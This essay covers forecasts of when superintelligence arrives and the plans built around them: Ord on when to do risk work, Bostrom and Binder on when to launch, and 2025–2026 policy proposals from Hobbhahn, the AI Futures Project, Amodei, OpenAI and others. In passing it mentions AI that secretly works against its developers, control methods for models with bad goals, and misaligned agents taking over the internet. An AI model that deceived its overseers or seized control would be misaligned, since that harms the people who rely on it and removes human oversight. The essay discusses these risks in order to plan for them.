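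Suppose a forecaster thinks the first effect is stronger. She gives catastrophe a 25% chance if superintelligence arrives before 2035 and a 10% chance if it arrives later this century. She also thinks there is a 20% chance it arrives in the first period and a 60% chance it arrives in the second, so the total risk is 0.2 × 25% + 0.6 × 10%, or 11%. Evidence of faster progress then leads her to change the arrival chances to 50% and 30%. The total risk rises to 15.5%, although she still gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by 2100.

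### What to do now and what to leave for later

Ord (2014), in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, asks when a given amount of work does the most good. His main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer may find that developers built another kind, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

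He gives four reasons to start some work early:

- **Setting direction.** If a field is working on the wrong problem, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement.** A researcher who trains early can use her skills for longer, and the same goes for an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. Growing too fast, however, can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.
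- **Work that must happen in sequence.** Adding people doesn't always shorten a project in which each step depends on the last. Ord is least sure how much this matters.

He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Both figures are rough guesses. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or helps a new field gain academic respect.

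Ord based this advice on Müller and Bostrom's poll, which gave even odds of human-level AI within about 25 to 35 years. He therefore recommended spending the next decade, which has now passed, mostly on setting direction and building the field, and then doing more research on specific risks. For someone who now expects superintelligence in the 2030s, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait, since researchers can already test safety methods on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Someone who expects it in the 2080s has more reason to keep following the 2014 advice.

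Ord later added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing specific research sooner. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so one more person makes a bigger difference. Suppose the value of an extra year of research is inversely proportional to the number of researcher-years already done. An extra year does a hundred times as much good if superintelligence arrives after 1,000 researcher-years as it does if superintelligence arrives after 100,000. This is a reason to prepare for early dates even if they are not the most likely.

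Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The chance of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. Someone who put that chance at 70% would have to reduce the value by 70%, and would usually choose a quicker project. Ord guesses that a project needing five to ten years would still be a person's best option about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

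### Choosing which dates to prepare for

The most likely arrival date may not deserve the most preparation. Suppose a foundation can fund one more safety team and must choose which period the team should prepare for. The team's work helps only if superintelligence arrives in that period.

| Arrival of superintelligence | Chance | Value of the work if so | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 4 | 1.2 |
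| 2030 to 2050 | 40% | 2 | 0.8 |
| Later or never | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |

The foundation should choose the earliest period, although the middle one is more likely. The earliest period has a value of 4 because few other people would have time to prepare for such an early arrival.

But perhaps a new team can't finish much before 2030. If its work for that period is worth only 1, the expected value drops to 0.3, and the foundation should prepare for 2030 to 2050 instead, even though the forecast hasn't changed. With these probabilities, the earliest period comes first only if the work for it is worth more than about 2.7, so two people who agree about dates can have different priorities.

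The foundation also shouldn't put every new team into the early period. If each extra team in a period is worth half as much as the one before, the teams preparing for an early arrival are worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and those preparing for the middle period are worth 0.8 and 0.4. The best way to divide four teams is then two for each period.

Some work helps no matter when superintelligence arrives. A team whose work was worth 1.5 in all three periods would have an expected value of 1.5, higher than any row in the table. Ord favours flexible resources such as money, political influence and committed supporters because people can use them on whatever problem turns out to matter most. They are less useful if superintelligence arrives before anyone has used them.

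### Whether a modest chance is enough

Many people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century still accept that it might. Ord compares a government that ignores this possibility to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if the volcano won't erupt just because experts think it probably won't. Waiting until the date is certain may leave time for only a hurried response.

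Suppose superintelligence has only a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 5% chance of killing everyone if it does. The risk of extinction is then 1%, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, not counting future generations.

The main practical objection is that money and researchers have other uses. If a $10 billion programme removed a hundredth of that risk, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. A health charity that could save a life for $5,000 would do more good with the money. If the programme removed a tenth of the risk, it would cost $1,250 a life and do more good than the charity. A modest chance of arrival therefore justifies some preparation, but the right amount depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, which is harder to estimate than the date.

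Some advocates try to avoid this comparison by counting everyone who might live in the future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the group of galaxies containing ours could support about 10²³ people at a time, assuming ten billion around each star. By that estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today.

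The objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any scheme, provided someone claimed that the scheme had a minute chance of protecting the future. Nobody can tell whether a particular project lowers the risk by one in ten trillion or raises it by the same amount. This is a good reason to reject arguments that need such tiny probabilities, but the volcano argument doesn't need them. It assumes a 1% risk and a programme that removes a tenth of it.

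David Thorstad makes a different criticism in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). He argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple version, humanity faces the same risk every century. A higher risk makes it more likely that removing this century's risk prevents a catastrophe, but it also shortens the future that would be saved, and the two effects cancel out. If the risk is 20%, humanity can expect about five centuries once it has made this one safe, so removing this century's risk gains 20% of five centuries, which is one century. If the risk is 1%, removing it gains 1% of a hundred centuries, which is also one.

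The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in each later century, removing this century's risk adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. Superintelligence might create this pattern, with high risk around its arrival and much lower risk once people have safe AI to help with other threats. But this is an extra assumption, because a high estimate of this century's risk doesn't imply that later risk will be low.

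### Whether delay is good

A forecast can also lead people to ask whether they should try to change the date. Bostrom's 2003 paper argues that a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should put lowering existential risk ahead of speed. Even on his most cautious estimate, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling other stars. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a 50-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only about one in twenty million.

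That calculation ignores the other risks people face while they wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time danger of launching superintelligence against these background risks. In his model, waiting is worthwhile only while another year of safety work improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the yearly background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety research removes 5% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 2%. That would take about 45 years if the risk started at 20%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

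In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks instead what is best for people who are already alive. His 2003 paper had already said that anyone who cares mainly about existing people must balance safety against speed. He now starts from the premise that, without superintelligence, most people alive today will die within decades. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then give them a longer average life than never launching it, as long as the chance of extinction was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

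People could also wait, so the 97% isn't a recommended level of risk. More people die with each year of waiting, but safety research can lower the danger. The table shows the delays Bostrom finds best for several combinations of the initial risk and the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
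|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If progress is slow, waiting isn't worthwhile unless the risk is very high, and very fast progress soon removes most of the risk. The longer delays depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount future years of life by 3% a year, the 14.3-year delay in the top row becomes about 76 years.

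The two moral views can disagree about a delay even if they agree on every probability. Suppose, for example, that a ten-year delay would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 15%. If only humanity's survival matters, and there are no background risks, the delay is clearly good. But at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, about 22% of the people alive today would die during the delay. A typical person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence would fall from 80% to 66% (0.78 × 85%).

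Critics commenting on the paper argue that living people care about their children and humanity continuing after them, not only about living long. One critic adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a remote chance of immortality. Another commenter replies that most people's spending, family size and politics show little concern for the distant future, and cites a survey in which respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom answers that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, and that people love their parents as well as their children.

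The criticism is strong if someone uses the model to choose a policy, since even a fairly weak concern for future generations could outweigh the harm of a few years' delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people have more to gain from an early launch than younger ones, but Häggström, who is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65.

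Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers could learn much more in that time because they would have the actual system to test and could use it to help with the work. The plan depends on developers being able to contain the system during the pause and being willing to stop just when their rivals are catching up.

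He also warns that a badly managed pause could make things worse. If people paused too early and saw no benefit, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended.

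## What plans exist for an early, late or uncertain arrival of superintelligence?

Some plans for superintelligence assume that it will arrive within a few years unless somebody intervenes. Others depend on having decades, or set rules meant to work whenever it arrives. The plans differ in their first steps, how much time they require, and how much of the work would still be useful if superintelligence arrived earlier or later than expected.

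### Plans for an early arrival

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sketched a minimum plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). He thought a company might plausibly have AI able to replace its best researchers by 2027, and he didn't count on a breakthrough in AI safety before then. He therefore set only two goals: protecting the company's model and methods from theft, and ensuring that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research isn't secretly working against its developers. His first steps included keeping models' reasoning in text that people can read, monitoring that reasoning much more closely, and developing "control" methods, which limit the harm a model can do even if its goals are bad.

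This plan requires no delay, so a company could start it without anyone else's agreement. If superintelligence comes later than 2027, most of the work will still be useful, because later models will also need guarding and monitoring. The plan is riskier if AI improves very fast, because it leaves much of the safety problem for AI to solve, and people would have little time to check the answers.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, describes what the project recommends, not what it predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as an argument that a treaty on computation must replace voluntary promises by companies. Even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production,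 the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the project's economic model.

Governments could go further and dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. But a secret project with, say, 100,000 chips might then gain a strategic advantage, because nobody else would have comparable AI. It would gain much less under Plan A.

A reader commenting on the announcement of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* thought it assumed that political leaders would accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028. He found that implausible, and asked why the plan left out the possibility that the US government might simply take over the AI companies. *Plan A* acknowledges a lot of uncertainty about strategy, and the project's post on further work lists open questions about whether the plan is feasible or even desirable.

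By November, the project expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, so governments that followed that schedule and acted only in 2028 might be too late. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. But if superintelligence would not have arrived before 2045 anyway, such a treaty would restrict AI for years with little benefit.

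Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even "an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes that every leading company first let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, because no one can otherwise verify promises to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of AI, with government help, before coordination with authoritarian governments.

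In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay from the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader limits on the pace of development. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* in The Straits Times, the speed limit would stop companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones during the new model's first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own.

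The time gained depends on how many models separate today's AI from superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would follow once AI began to build its own successors. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Unless the responsible agency extended the waits, the real gain would be smaller, because companies could keep using their older models for research during each wait.

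Häggström compares the danger to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85. His complaint about the 14 days is fair, but the longer legal version, a 90-day wait, is a more serious proposal. It would also do little harm if superintelligence arrived later than forecast, because 90 days matter much less when each new model takes years to develop.

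### What a later date would allow

With more time, researchers can attempt projects that may produce nothing useful for a decade, such as a mathematical theory of why a trained network behaves as it does. Funders can also pay to train people who have not yet entered the field.

When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, its head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. In 2018, it began offering doctoral students fellowships of up to five years. A student who started that year could finish in 2023, thirteen years before the end of Karnofsky's twenty-year period. One who starts in 2026 would finish in about 2031, too late to help if the November forecasts are right. Whether such a programme is a good choice can therefore depend on the arrival date, although a student's early research may be useful before she graduates.

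Laws and institutions take at least as long. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many duties starting later. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, the agency opened in 1957, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970. Even official planning can lag behind AI. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025, according to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It released that newer set fourteen months later.

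If superintelligence arrives early, unfinished institutions may be of little use. Governments can reduce that risk by passing the simplest rules first, such as a duty to report incidents, and adding the rest as they learn more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's version of this, in which companies agree on voluntary standards while legislators work on laws.

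### Plans that don't name a date

A company can promise to act when its models reach a measured level of ability, so it doesn't have to predict when AI will become dangerous. It chooses a dangerous ability, designs tests for it, sets a threshold, and decides which safeguards it needs before going further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes this approach, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes. This works only if the company keeps its promise. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate, but in February 2026 the company dropped that pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

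Triggers don't remove the need to forecast. If a company tests its models every six months and needs a year to build the safeguards, it must set the threshold at the level its models will reach 18 months before they become dangerous. That is about a third of the dangerous level if ability doubles every year, but about one twenty-third if it doubles every four months. A company that underestimates the pace will set the threshold too high and get the warning too late.

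In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI would measure a model partly by its perplexity. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still supervise what models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

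The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, goes much further. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Because the ban would last until these conditions are met, the proposal makes sense whether superintelligence becomes possible in 2028 or 2080.

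But the conditions are hard to apply. The statement gives no test for whether a consensus exists, and scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying something close to it. A regulator would also have to decide which projects to stop before anyone knew how capable the resulting AI would be. These are serious problems for a law, but a short public statement can still show politicians that many people want such a law.

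William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse plan for rapid change rather than for a particular year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the normal speed, leaders facing something like the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have the equivalent of little more than one day to respond. Besides loss of control over AI, they worry about new weapons, small groups seizing power, the treatment of digital minds, and who will own resources in space.

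MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all of these problems for superintelligence to help solve, because some will arrive before that help does and some opportunities will close early. For example, countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space while none of them knows which will be able to reach those resources first. Their agenda therefore includes work on institutions, preventing seizures of power, and getting useful AI to decision-makers early. Much of this would be valuable whenever superintelligence arrives, although detailed rules for digital minds could be badly wrong if people write them decades too soon.

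Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a normal technology. Because people disagree about the future, they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They favour stronger cyber defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* makes a similar case for resilience, but points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread power but require strong defences against misuse.

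Resilience seems worth building in almost any future where harm is limited and people have time to recover. It is much less reassuring if AI could permanently take control, because nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Better cyber defences might help prevent a takeover, but they can't replace knowing how to build a safe superintelligence.

Some planners compare several futures and look for steps that make sense in all of them. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations did this in July 2026. They mapped two very different economic futures and worked backwards to find actions worth taking that year in either one.

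### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese state media also rejected it, and the *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which requires far less trust than a limit on development.

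Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his complaint that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to help incumbents, which can afford large legal teams, keep others out. A law could limit both dangers with appeals, fixed time limits and exemptions for smaller companies, but a regulator that can block training would still have a lot of power.

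Amodei opposes stopping AI altogether. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would notice if it weren't. They disagree mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be, so they would still disagree even if everyone agreed on when it will arrive.

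### Acting too late or too early

Acting too late could do irreversible harm, while an unnecessary delay can be ended. But delays cost money, postpone medical and scientific advances, and can make a careful company lose its lead. Amodei called Anthropic's recent six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A false alarm can also make people less willing to respond to the next one.

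The evidence is mixed on whether early warnings make later ones less credible. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI, but companies kept going. Amodei now says a slowdown would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Three years after the letter, he called for a slowdown himself, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support, so the early alarm evidently hadn't discredited the idea. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the latest warning as one its author has heard since 2019, and notes that it came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

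As an invented example of how much this loss of trust could matter, suppose a first campaign for a slowdown has a 40% chance of success. If campaigners start now and superintelligence is decades away, any slowdown they win will have lapsed by the time it is needed, and a second campaign will have only a 25% chance. If they wait, they will have no chance of slowing an early arrival but will keep the 40% chance of slowing a late one.

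| Chance of an early arrival | Chance of a slowdown when needed, if they campaign now | Chance if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |

Campaigning now is better once the chance of an early arrival exceeds about 27%. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts would put the chance well above that, while someone who shares the expert panel's view of AGI would put it well below. To ask for evaluators, better security or a rule that takes effect at a measured threshold, campaigners need only claim that an early arrival is possible, so a late one wouldn't prove them wrong.

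The British government has taken roughly this position. Its AI Security Institute thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but is not certain, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. The most aggressive forecasts suggest AI could have taken over AI research by then, so the preparatory work may matter more than the summit. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promises that the institute will publish details of new international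 standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the measures in force are voluntary, and the strictest apply only to Anthropic.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Law since January 2026 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI has made the same commitment |
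| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including controls inside companies and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | In force at Anthropic |
| Delay in training Anthropic's next model | In force until at least January 2027 |
| Pause in Anthropic's general releases of new frontier models | In force |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposal by Amodei |
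| Shared limits on superintelligence | Proposal by OpenAI |
| Manchester Compact | British goal for November 2027 |
| Plan A's international agreement, or a ban on superintelligence | Not in force |

Some of these commitments are weaker in practice than on paper. Mowshowitz says evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also worries that companies could satisfy a legal duty to assess risks with a document written mainly for the regulator.

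Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's training delay either, because they never saw the original schedule. But Tech Trenches points out that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to check, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

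### How plans change the forecasts

A forecast of early superintelligence can persuade people to delay it, which makes the original date hard to test. Plan A therefore gives two dates, 2030 without intervention and 2040 with it. A forecast can also bring superintelligence sooner, if a government believes the winner of the race will gain lasting power and spends more on it as a result.

If the leading company pauses, it can delay superintelligence by no more than its lead over the next company. If it is two months ahead and waits six weeks, the first superintelligence might arrive six weeks later. If it is only two weeks ahead, a rival passes it during the wait, and superintelligence arrives just two weeks later. OpenAI says that its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that without shared standards, a company that stops can't tell whether others have stopped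 too.

Rules can also make progress harder to measure. If companies expect a legal waiting period to begin on a certain day, they have a reason to finish training before that day. If regulators set a limit on perplexity, companies can look for improvements that perplexity doesn't capture.

Elon Musk has suggested that AI research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Public benchmark results would then level off while unreleased models kept improving, and forecasters who relied on those results would wrongly move their predicted dates later. Evaluators with access to the unreleased models could correct that mistake if companies let them publish their findings.
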